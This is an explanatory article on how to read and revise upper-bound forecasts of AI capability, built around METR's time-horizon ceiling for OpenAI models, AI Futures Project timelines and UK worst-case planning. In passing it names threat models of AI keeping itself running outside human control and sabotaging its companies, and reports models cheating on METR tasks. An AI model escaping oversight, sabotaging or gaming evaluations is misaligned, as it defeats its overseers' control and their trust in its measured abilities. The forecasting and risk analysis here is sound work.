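# Upper-bound forecasts of near-term AI progress: how to read them and when to revise them

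## What an upper-bound forecast says

An upper-bound forecast of AI progress is an estimate of the furthest AI capability could get by a certain date. This upper bound, or ceiling, is higher than a central prediction, which is a forecaster's single best guess. The forecaster expects actual progress to exceed the ceiling rarely or never.

In November 2025 METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, published a ceiling of this kind for OpenAI's models. It had just estimated the time horizon of the company's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning it expected the model to succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled human that long. METR then extrapolated the past trend aggressively and arrived at a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It added that most reasonable extrapolations would stay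 below 20 hours. These projections assumed that no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large jump in computing power would break the trend.

METR did not think 13 hours likely. It had seen time horizons double about every seven months over the long run and about every four months more recently. At those rates, 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to between four and a half and six and a half hours in five months. A central prediction would fall around that range, and the upper bound was two to three times as high. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, was within the range, at about 5.7 hours in the METR figures that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* collects.

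METR published the higher number because it wanted to know whether OpenAI's next models might speed up AI research more than tenfold, or might get enough resources to keep running outside anyone's control. It judged that either would take more capability than even a 20-hour horizon implied. A forecast of the most likely outcome is of little use for that question. If an aggressive forecast still falls short of the danger level, the risk is low and a more exact forecast is unnecessary. Setting the ceiling too low is also worse than setting it too high, because it can lead people to judge a dangerous model safe, while too high a ceiling causes some needless worry.

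### One forecast, several numbers

Behind a ceiling and a central prediction there is usually one probability distribution, meaning a list of the possible outcomes with a chance attached to each. Take an invented forecaster who is thinking about the longest time horizon that any AI will have reached by next December. She writes down ten outcomes that she considers equally likely, in hours:

12, 16, 16, 16, 20, 20, 28, 32, 40, 60

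The mode is the single most likely value, here 16 hours, which appears three times. The median is the value the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, here 20 hours, with four outcomes lower and four higher. The mean is the ordinary average, 260 divided by 10, or 26 hours. A quantile, or percentile, is the value below which the outcome falls with a given probability. Nine of the ten outcomes fall below 60 hours, so 60 hours is her 90th percentile. The median is the 50th percentile. Real forecasters usually draw a smooth curve instead of listing ten cases, but the same definitions apply.

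So she could truthfully give four journalists four different figures, 16, 20, 26 and 60 hours, without changing her mind. Only the 60 is an upper bound, and she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of reaching it. METR's 13 hours 25 minutes was a 97.5th percentile, so under METR's model the chance of reaching it was one in forty.

The invented outcomes cluster at the low end and thin out toward the high end. It is reasonable to expect this shape for time horizons because they grow by doubling. If a forecaster's median is 20 hours and she thinks progress could run one doubling ahead or behind, her range is 10 to 40 hours, which is symmetric in doublings but extends further above the median than below it in hours. In a distribution with a long upper tail, the mode is usually lowest, then the median, then the mean, and a single extreme outcome can badly distort the mean. Changing the 60 in the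 list to 600 raises the mean to 80 hours, higher than nine of the ten outcomes, but leaves the mode and median unchanged. This is a good reason to use the median as the central prediction.

### Capability by a date, and the date of a capability

Forecasters can ask how capable AI will be by a given date, as METR did with April 2026, or when AI will reach a given capability, which is what people usually mean by "AI timelines". Answering one question partly answers the other.

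Write C(t) for the longest time horizon that any AI has reached by date t, and T(c) for the first date on which some AI reaches a horizon of c hours. An AI reaches c hours on or before date t exactly when the record at date t stands at c hours or more. The two chances must therefore be equal:

P(T(c) ≤ t) = P(C(t) ≥ c)

The hypothetical forecaster gave a 10% chance that the record would be 60 hours or more by December. This is equivalent to a 10% chance that the 60-hour horizon arrives by December, so December is the 10th percentile of its arrival date. The rest of her list converts in the same way.

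| Time horizon | Chance that AI reaches it by December | Where December falls among its possible arrival dates |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 90% | 90th percentile |
| 28 hours | 40% | 40th percentile |
| 40 hours | 20% | 20th percentile |
| 60 hours | 10% | 10th percentile |

An upper bound on capability at a given date also gives the earliest plausible date for that capability. If a forecast gives a 90% chance that time horizons will be no more than 60 hours by December, it gives a 10% chance that they will pass 60 hours before then. The 90th percentile for capability is therefore the 10th percentile for the arrival date. METR's bound implied that April 2026 was about the earliest plausible date for an OpenAI model with a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes.

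The conversion works because C(t) is a record, and records never fall, but it also requires the capability to mean the same thing in both questions. If one question covers any model inside a company and the other covers only models on public sale, the two probabilities can differ. A forecast for a single December also gives only one point on each capability's arrival curve. To find the median arrival date of the 60-hour horizon, the forecaster would have to make the same kind of list for later dates until she reached one by which she gave 60 hours a 50% chance.

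An upper bound on AI progress is an early date, because faster progress reaches a milestone sooner, but readers often take "upper bound" to mean the latest date. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, regularly publishes dates for a milestone at which AI takes over a leading AI company's coding. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gave mid-2027 as his 10th percentile, mid-2032 as his median and 2085 as his 90th percentile. His upper bound on progress is therefore mid-2027. The 2085 date is an upper bound on the wait and describes a world in which AI progress is very slow. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo stated part of his own view as a probability for a given year, with a 6% chance that there would still be no artificial general intelligence in 2050. That puts 2050 at his 94th percentile, so it also describes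 very slow progress.

Even experts don't convert reliably between the probability of a milestone by a given year and the year that matches a given probability. As the AI Futures Project points out, a 2023 survey of AI researchers found huge differences depending on which one they were asked for. A consistent forecaster's answers to both questions would fit the same probability curve. Two survey results that seem to disagree about AI may therefore differ only because the question took a different form.

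### Time horizon

Forecasters of near-term AI progress most often measure it by time horizon, so an upper bound is usually a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a running record of these measurements. METR gives each model a large set of software tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also publishes the 80% horizon, which for recent models is roughly four to ten times shorter, so an upper bound in hours means little without its success rate.

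The time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an AI can keep working. When models can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. Few jobs are like this, so an 8-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do any job for a day. Horizons also vary widely across kinds of task. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a computer screen.

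The scale is also uneven in places. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relation between task length and difficulty was close to regular. This is somewhat reassuring for upper bounds set at today's horizons, which are far above 30 minutes.

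In late 2026, the most capable models are at the limit of what METR's older task set can measure. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in spring 2026, had a time horizon of about 17 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set are unreliable. The main limitation is the shortage of long tasks. When METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took humans eight hours or more, and 26 of those times were estimated rather than measured. Cheating makes the results still less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got about 11 hours if it counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of the three estimates robust.

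METR published new measurements on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

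### Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The score depends less on any one set of tasks than the time horizon does, but its unit has no everyday meaning. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 points and its growth at 15 points a year. For scale, it also found that the leading AI company's revenue had so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points.

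Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR, which spent 11 weeks studying the company's research, found that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A ceiling based on the older pace would have been too low for Anthropic by the end of 2025, unless it included a generous margin.

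### Automated Coder

The coding milestone in Lifland's forecast is called Automated Coder. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, an AI qualifies once the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Unlike the time horizon and the ECI, the milestone is a threshold, so forecasters give dates for it instead of levels.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the company had not reached the Automated Coder milestone by autumn 2026. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, which is close to the milestone's definition. The median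 answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The comparison is inexact because researchers are not quite the same group as software engineers and the question covered only three months, but an Automated Coder would be worth all of the company's engineers.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave a probability distribution for when an Automated Coder would arrive, assuming AI progress goes as fast as technically feasible.

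| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three forecasters nearly agreed on how soon an Automated Coder could arrive but disagreed widely on how long it might take. Their 10th percentiles, which are the ceilings on progress, lie within five months of each other, while their medians span more than two years and their 90th percentiles span forty years. Lifland's ceiling had barely moved since December 2025, although his median had come forward by about two and a half years.

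In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is harder to reach than Automated Coder. It means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In the group's model, full automation of coding comes first, so Lifland's August median of 2030 for Automated Coder no longer fits what he expects.

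## Five different claims that are called an upper bound

In one report, METR called its figure of 13 hours 25 minutes an upper bound, a worst case and an aggressive extrapolation. Other forecasters use these words for quite different claims. A forecaster who gives a ceiling of 20 hours for the longest time horizon any AI will have reached by December could mean any of five things.

| Claim | What it means for a ceiling of 20 hours | What would count against it | What it implies about the median |
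|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | There is a 90% chance that the record will be no more than 20 hours | Over many forecasts, breaches much more or much less often than one time in ten | It is below 20 hours |
| Conditional bound | If the trend does not break, there is a 90% chance that the record will be no more than 20 hours | Frequent breaches while the trend holds | It is below 20 hours if the trend does not break |
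| Limit | The record cannot pass 20 hours, because some input will run out | A single breach | It is no higher than 20 hours |
| Fast scenario | Progress could plausibly be fast enough to reach 20 hours, and people should prepare for that | Proof that a step in the scenario is impossible, or that much faster progress is also plausible | Usually that it is below 20 hours, but not by how much |
| Earliest-date statement | AI could reach 20 hours as early as December | Arrival well before December, or proof that December was never realistic | Usually that AI will reach 20 hours later than December |

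An AI with a 25-hour horizon in December would refute the limit and be mild evidence against the quantile. If the trend had broken, it would be no evidence against the conditional bound.

### A quantile of a full forecast

In the notation used earlier, with C(t) as the record at date t, a 90th percentile of 20 hours means:

P(C(December) ≤ 20 hours) = 0.9

The forecaster has to allow for everything that could happen by December, including breakthroughs and chip shortages.

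Outcomes should exceed a true 90th percentile 10% of the time, so one breach cannot refute the forecast, but it is evidence against it. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a forecaster's ceilings are true 90th percentiles, and thinks that if they aren't, outcomes exceed them 40% of the time. After one breach, she should be only 50% sure. If the ceiling holds instead, her confidence should rise only to 86%.

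A long record is more informative. If ten ceilings on unrelated questions are true 90th percentiles, the chance of three or more breaches is about 7%, and the chance of four or more is about 1%. The chance that thirty such ceilings all hold is only 4%, so a forecaster whose thirty ceilings all held has probably been setting them too high. But ceilings on AI progress are usually related. One acceleration can breach ten of them at once, which is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

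The size of a breach also matters, but a single quantile doesn't show how large a breach the forecaster thought possible, so it is better to publish several. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a median of 24 hours for the record time horizon at the end of 2026 and a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a measured time horizon of about 17 hours that spring. The forecaster had been 80% confident that the record would pass about 15 hours by the end of the year, but not necessarily with most of the year left. Although the measurement was very uncertain, it suggested that the whole distribution was too low.

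Forecasters often don't say which quantile they are giving, or whether it is a quantile at all. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that nobody can evaluate a single-number forecast without knowing this. Statisticians can sometimes infer it from a long enough series of forecasts and outcomes. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, did this for the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth and a European weather centre's forecasts of rain in London. Both sets of forecasts tended to exaggerate when extreme outcomes seemed to be coming. Few AI forecasters have published enough comparable upper bounds for this, so they need to state the quantile themselves.

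### A bound that depends on a condition

METR's bound for OpenAI's models was conditional:

P(C(April 2026) ≤ 13 hours 25 minutes | no break in the trend) = 0.975

The vertical bar means "given that", so a breach counts against this claim only if the trend held. If the trend broke, the outcome doesn't test the claim.

Trends in AI do break. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared progress since 2023 with a single straight trend and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. If a forecaster had set a ceiling in early 2024, before reasoning models came out, on the condition that the existing trend continued, progress could easily have passed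 it without proving her wrong, because the condition no longer held. Anyone who had prepared only for levels below that ceiling would still have been unprepared for what happened.

A planner therefore needs the overall chance of a breach, which also depends on how likely a break is:

P(breach) = P(breach | no break) × P(no break) + P(breach | break) × P(break)

In late 2025, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research estimated in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that trend-breaking breakthroughs in AI happen about once every ten years, which is roughly a 5% chance in any half-year. If every such break led to a breach, METR's 2.5% would become about 7%. The arrival of reasoning models suggests that breaks may be more common. At one every three years, or about 15% per half-year, the chance of a breach could be as high as 17%, so the condition can easily matter more than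 the percentage attached to the bound.

Someone must also be able to check the condition separately from the outcome. If the only sign of a break in the trend is that progress passed the ceiling, no result could count against the bound. METR partly avoided this problem by naming the possible causes of a break in advance. OpenAI's staff could recognise a breakthrough or a jump in computing power before anyone tested the new model. OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour figure, but METR did not independently verify the company's assurances, and outsiders cannot check them.

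### A limit that progress cannot pass

Someone who claims a limit assigns zero probability to a breach. The usual argument is that AI of a certain capability needs a minimum amount of some input, such as computing power or training data, and that not enough of it will exist by the forecast date. A single breach shows that a premise was false. Either there was more of the input than expected or developers found a way to use less. Critics can also challenge the premises before the date arrives, which makes a limit easier to test early than a quantile.

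A limit barely constrains the central prediction. A forecaster who believes that computing power rules out anything above 1,000 hours could have a median forecast of 900 hours or 10 hours.

Forecasters who want to be sure that nothing will exceed a limit often have to set it very high, and it may then hold only because it is so loose. For example, optimists and sceptics about AI would both expect that no AI will have a time horizon of 100,000 hours by next month, so if that forecast came true, it would not be evidence for either side.

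Other kinds of ceiling can also be too loose. If METR had set its ceiling at 2,000 hours, it would have been much less likely to be exceeded, but METR could not have concluded from it that the risk was low. A useful test is whether any well-informed person would have bet against the ceiling, and whether anyone would have acted differently if it had been higher.

### A fast scenario

A fast scenario describes a course of events that is plausible and would be hard to cope with. The claim is that things could go this way and that people should be ready if they do. Nearly every detailed scenario is wrong in some detail, so the probability that matters is the chance of progress at least that fast. Scenarios do not always include this estimate.

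Redwood Research's article, for example, describes what would have to happen for Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" to come true. Anthropic had said that it expected AI that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027. The article works backwards from March 2027 to a timeline in which AI makes research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, when it also completes most engineering tasks that would take a human many months. AI fully automates research engineering in December. The author put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at only about 6%.

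OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents still failed most research tasks lasting four to eight hours. The differences between research and engineering tasks, and between OpenAI and Anthropic, probably don't explain a gap between hours and months, so progress was well behind the scenario. This makes powerful AI by March 2027 less likely, but it doesn't show that the scenario was a bad one to consider, because its author had expected it not to happen. A fast scenario fails as a planning case if one of its steps was impossible from the start, or if the author left out something much more demanding that was also plausible.

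### An earliest-date statement

"AI could do this by 2027" and "AI will do this in 2027 at the earliest" sound alike but make different claims. With T(c) as the date on which AI first reaches capability c, they are:

P(T(c) ≤ 2027) is high enough to matter

P(T(c) < 2027) is close to zero

If the capability arrives in 2025, the "at the earliest" claim was wrong, while the "could" claim was correct and perhaps too cautious. If it hasn't arrived by 2030, neither claim was clearly wrong. Someone who says "could" to mean a 10% chance expects the capability not to arrive by the date nine times in ten.

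A date that readers take for the earliest possible one can be the forecaster's central prediction, because the wording rarely makes the probability clear. Redwood Research took "we expect" to mean a chance above 50%, and "could" to mean perhaps above 25%. If a forecaster gives AI a 25% chance of arriving by a date, their median is later than that date, but if they give it 50%, the date is their median and they must think AI could easily arrive sooner. By Redwood's reasoning, a company that thinks powerful AI is more likely than not to arrive by early 2027 should give it more than a 25% chance of arriving before October 2026.

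### The same ceiling with different centres

Even a properly stated quantile leaves the central prediction open. Suppose that two forecasters, Ada and Ben, each write down ten equally likely values for the record time horizon in December, in hours:

Ada: 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 15, 16, 17, 18, 20

Ben: 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 7, 9, 12, 20

In both lists, nine of the ten outcomes are below 20 hours, so 20 hours is the 90th percentile for both. Ada's median is 15 hours and Ben's is 5. Ada is certain that the record will be at least 10 hours, while Ben gives this a 20% chance. If they published only their ceilings, they would seem to agree.

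If the record in December is 6 hours, both ceilings will have held, so a reader who knew only the ceilings could not tell which forecast was better. Ben's was good because 6 hours is close to his median, while Ada's was bad because the outcome is lower than anything she thought possible.

A reader needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was to estimate a median from a ceiling. Ben's ceiling is two doublings above his median, and Ada's is less than half a doubling above hers. Dividing every published ceiling by the same factor would therefore give the wrong median for at least one of them.

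### Why a planner may want a ceiling

A planner who has to prepare for AI progress may care more about the ceiling than about the median, because falling short often costs more than preparing too much. Say that each unit of preparation she lacks costs Cu, and each unit she turns out not to need costs Co. Let F(q) be the probability that the outcome is no higher than q. If she has prepared for level q and is considering one more unit, there are two possibilities. With probability F(q) she won't need it and will waste Co. With probability 1 − F(q) she will need it and will save Cu. She should keep adding units until the expected waste equals the expected saving:

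Co × F(q) = Cu × (1 − F(q))

F(q) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

Preparing for the quantile Cu/(Cu + Co) therefore minimizes the expected loss. If falling short is nine times as bad per unit as over-preparing, this quantile is the 90th percentile. If the two are equally bad, it is the median. METR's 97.5th percentile suits someone who thinks falling short is 39 times as bad.

Shops face this problem when they order goods that won't keep, and *Notes on the Newsvendor Model* calls the fraction the critical ratio. The economist Francis Edgeworth worked on a similar problem in 1888, asking how much cash a bank should hold against withdrawals. The result also explains why a high quantile can be a sensible forecast to publish. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) treats any single-number forecast as a decision that should depend on the consequences of being wrong, and recommends this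 quantile when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other.

Suppose a company is preparing its monitoring for AIs with longer time horizons. Each hour it falls short costs 9, and each hour it over-prepares costs 1. If it trusts Ben, its expected cost is 25.5 if it prepares for his median of 5 hours and 12.5 if it prepares for 20 hours. If it trusts Ada, its expected cost is 11 if it prepares for her median and 5 if it prepares for 20 hours. In both cases, no other level has a lower expected cost than 20 hours. The company doesn't need to know which forecaster has the better median, because the best level of preparation depends only on the ceiling they share.

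In experiments, people who face this problem tend to choose amounts too close to the average, so a planner who sees both a ceiling and a median may plan for a figure too close to the median.

The formula assumes that each extra unit of shortfall does the same harm, which is doubtful for the most serious risks from AI. If a model above a certain capability could keep itself running outside anyone's control, most of the harm would come from crossing that threshold, so the planner should look at the probability of crossing it. The formula also requires a quantile of the planner's whole forecast. A conditional bound leaves out cases where the condition fails, and these may be the most harmful.

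### The UK's reasonable worst-case scenario

Governments often have no full probability distribution for a risk and prepare for a chosen scenario instead. The UK has long used a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. In the scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill. Officials give this scenario a 5–25% likelihood over five years.

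The UK Government's *Risk assessments* page defines likelihood as the chance that the scenario occurs at least once in the period. If "the scenario" means a pandemic at least as severe as the planning case, that case is between the 75th and 95th percentiles of possible outcomes over the next five years. By the cost formula, it would suit a planner who thinks falling short is 3 to 19 times as bad as over-preparing. That range is reasonable for a pandemic but too wide to show whether the government has prepared for the right level.

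People can easily mistake a planning case for a forecast. Officials told Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, that there was a 3% chance of a pandemic in any year and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. The 3% was for a pandemic of any severity, and most would kill far fewer people, but a hurried reader might take it as the chance of 750,000 deaths. Dame Deirdre Hine had worried about this kind of misreading in her 2010 review of the response to swine flu.

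The main criticism is that planners relied too heavily on a single scenario. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, found that before Covid the government had only two such scenarios for infectious diseases in people. In 2019 these were an influenza pandemic with 820,000 deaths and an outbreak of a new disease with 200 deaths. Covid was a pandemic of a new disease, so it matched neither. Because planners took influenza to represent all pandemics, they gave too little thought to what a different disease would require, such as mass testing and contact tracing. The Inquiry recommended using several scenarios for each risk, up to and beyond the reasonable worst case.

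Mark Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, made a different criticism. He said the government was slow to act in early 2020 because it thought too much about whether the worst case would happen and too little about what was likely, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry's first report calls for fundamental reform to civil emergency planning*. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* gives this some support. All four UK governments knew that up to 80% of people could be infected in the worst case, yet they failed to act urgently and lost the month of February. If ministers had also had a clear central prediction, they might have seen that even the likely outcome called for action.

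Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil contingencies office from 2016 to 2020, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the office did not have the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. In its formal reply, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on one scenario and said that departments must now produce several. It defended the reasonable worst case as the right benchmark for general capabilities that are useful in many emergencies. This is convincing for things like emergency staff and stockpiles, because a more severe scenario mostly requires more of them. It is a weak defence of the planning before Covid, because preparing for a worse influenza pandemic would not have produced a contact-tracing system.

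The government classes AI itself as a chronic risk, like climate change, rather than a sudden emergency, and assesses chronic risks by a separate method. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in February a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, did not commit to including them.

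A ceiling on AI's time horizon can leave the same kind of gap as the influenza scenario. METR used its ceiling to assess two dangers. It also noted, but did not assess, a third: AI systems might sabotage the companies that use them, which could make later risks harder to manage. Raising the ceiling from 13 hours to 20 or 50 would not have covered this third danger.

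## Bounds built by extrapolating a trend

A forecaster can build an upper bound from a trend by measuring current capability, estimating how fast it has been growing, projecting it forward and allowing for error in both the starting level and the growth rate. METR described these steps in enough detail that a reader can roughly reproduce its bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models with a calculator.

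METR set a kind of upper bound in August 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5 and concluded that further incremental development was very unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold or produce AI that keeps itself running outside anyone's control, the two dangers it was assessing. "Incremental" meant a gain no larger than the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5. The time horizon was about 1 hour 34 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, so another gain of the same proportion would have reached about 3 hours 20 minutes.

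This bound had no date. It was also partly circular, because a gain large enough to breach it would not have counted as incremental. METR acknowledged the problem and said it would define later bounds by inputs, such as time or computing power. Three months later, its bound for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered six months of further development.

### The starting level

METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. It then fitted a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time t:

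P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit put h at 2 hours 42 minutes. The 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.8. On this shallow curve, the model has a 36% chance of success on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon and about a 15% chance on a task eight times as long.

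The tasks are only a sample of those METR could have written, and a different sample would have given a different horizon. METR estimates how much the sample matters with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples at random from the existing tasks, with repeats allowed, and fits the curve again each time. The tasks come in families of similar ones, so the bootstrap is hierarchical. It draws families first, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task (METR, 2026). Twenty variants of one problem give little more information than a single variant, so drawing tasks as if they were all unrelated would make the horizon look more certain than it is.

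For Codex-Max, the middle 95% of the resampled horizons ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The top of that interval is more than twice the central estimate.

### The projection to April 2026

METR used the same resamples to estimate Codex-Max's horizon and the growth rate across OpenAI's models. Because METR tests different models on the same tasks, a resample that leaves out hard tasks tends to raise every model's horizon, so the growth rate changes less than it would if the models' errors were unrelated.

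METR then extended each resample's trend from Codex-Max's horizon, as if OpenAI had reached that level 60 days before it released the model. This allowed for the time a company may have a model internally before release. METR picked 60 days before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. For a doubling time of d days, the projected horizon is:

H = h × 2^((days since release + 60) / d)

Codex-Max came out on November 19, 2025, 162 days before the end of April 2026. The shift adds 60 days, for a total of 222. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of all the projections, which gave 13 hours 25 minutes for April.

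A central projection uses the same formula with the best estimate of each number. The table compares it with a projection from the top of the interval for Codex-Max.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 42 minutes (central estimate) | 5.6 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 5 hours 50 minutes (top of the interval) | 12 hours | 20.6 hours |

The same rates give four and a half to six and a half hours for released models. The central projections are higher because they include the extra 60 days. METR's ceiling is close to the 12 hours projected from a high starting level and the slower, long-run rate.

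### How much came from the level and how much from the rate

The two sources of error are easiest to compare in doublings. The top of the interval for Codex-Max is 1.11 doublings above the central estimate. For the rate, METR estimates a long-run doubling time of 196 days across all companies on its older task set, with a 95% interval of 162 to 223 days. Over 222 days, the central rate gives 1.13 doublings and the fast end gives 1.37, a difference of only 0.24.

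If the two errors are independent and roughly normal on this scale, they combine like the sides of a right triangle:

√(1.11² + 0.24²) ≈ 1.14 doublings

Starting at 2 hours 42 minutes and adding 1.13 doublings of expected growth and 1.14 of margin gives 13.0 hours. The close match with 13 hours 25 minutes is partly luck, because METR used the rate for OpenAI's models alone and its errors were not fully independent. The split between growth and margin is probably about right. The margin was almost entirely an allowance for not knowing how capable Codex-Max already was. If METR had known the growth rate exactly, the ceiling would still have been 12.8 hours, whereas knowing Codex-Max's level exactly would have lowered it to about 7 hours.

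The interval for the rate doesn't account for how far back the trend is measured, which matters more. On the older task set, the doubling time since the start of 2024 was 109 days. At that rate, Codex-Max's central estimate grows to 11 hours by the end of April, and the top of its interval grows to 24. The upper figure exceeds the 20 hours that METR thought most reasonable extrapolations would stay below. Someone who thought the recent pace was the better guide had a fair case for a higher ceiling.

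METR also assumed that horizons grow exponentially. It had compared exponential growth with two other curves, using models released up to March 2025, and found that the exponential fitted much better. A later reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the data can't settle which curve is right. Over six months, the choice of curve hardly affects the ceiling. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon after 222 days is only about 5% higher than under steady growth. But the horizon becomes infinite after about three years and seven months, so METR's method is much safer for a six-month bound than for a five-year one.

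A more practical omission is the jump that a single release can make. The growth rate in each resample is an average over years, and individual models can land above or below the trend line. In the METR figures that Metavert collects, Anthropic's best horizon rose from 4.9 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It grew by a factor of 2.4 in about three months, while a 131-day doubling time would give about 1.6. Some of the difference is measurement error, but a ceiling for a particular month should include a margin for such jumps.

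### From hours to risk

METR used judgment to assess how dangerous AI at its ceiling would be. It noted that such AI would still fail more than half the time on tasks that take an expert over 20 hours. Codex-Max had failed all five attempts at each of two such tasks, writing a program that tells people when and where to stargaze and writing a text adventure game. The 80% horizon would probably be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so AI at the ceiling would also fail more than one time in five on tasks that take a day.

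METR argued that AI could speed up research tenfold only if its work needed hardly any checking. To work ten times as fast, engineers can spend at most a tenth of the time they spent before. Checking, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it themselves, at least in some areas. A system that fails a fifth of day-long tasks would therefore need too much checking. An AI would also have to be very reliable to keep hold of money and computers while police and fraud investigators looked for it.

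METR added that results on its tasks tend to overstate what AI can do in practice. Agents that solved hour-long coding problems made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a party. In a trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers got little or no benefit from AI even on short tasks, although the best models had time horizons of about an hour.

The trial went out of date before the period covered by the bound had ended. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, newer models sped developers up materially. METR could no longer reliably measure by how much, because some developers declined to take part or held back work that they expected AI to speed up. A material speed-up can still be far short of a tenfold one, and the argument about checking code doesn't depend on the trial. The conclusion for those six months was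 reasonable, but the evidence for it was weaker in February than in November.

### What happened by April

These are the horizons of the main models released before the deadline, as Metavert read them from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | Company | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 |
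| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9 to 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1 to 12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55.1 |

OpenAI's released models stayed well below 13 hours 25 minutes. METR also measured GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and the model's time horizon must have been below 12 hours, because METR still ranked Opus 4.6 first on March 20. METR had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 when it last updated its list in May.

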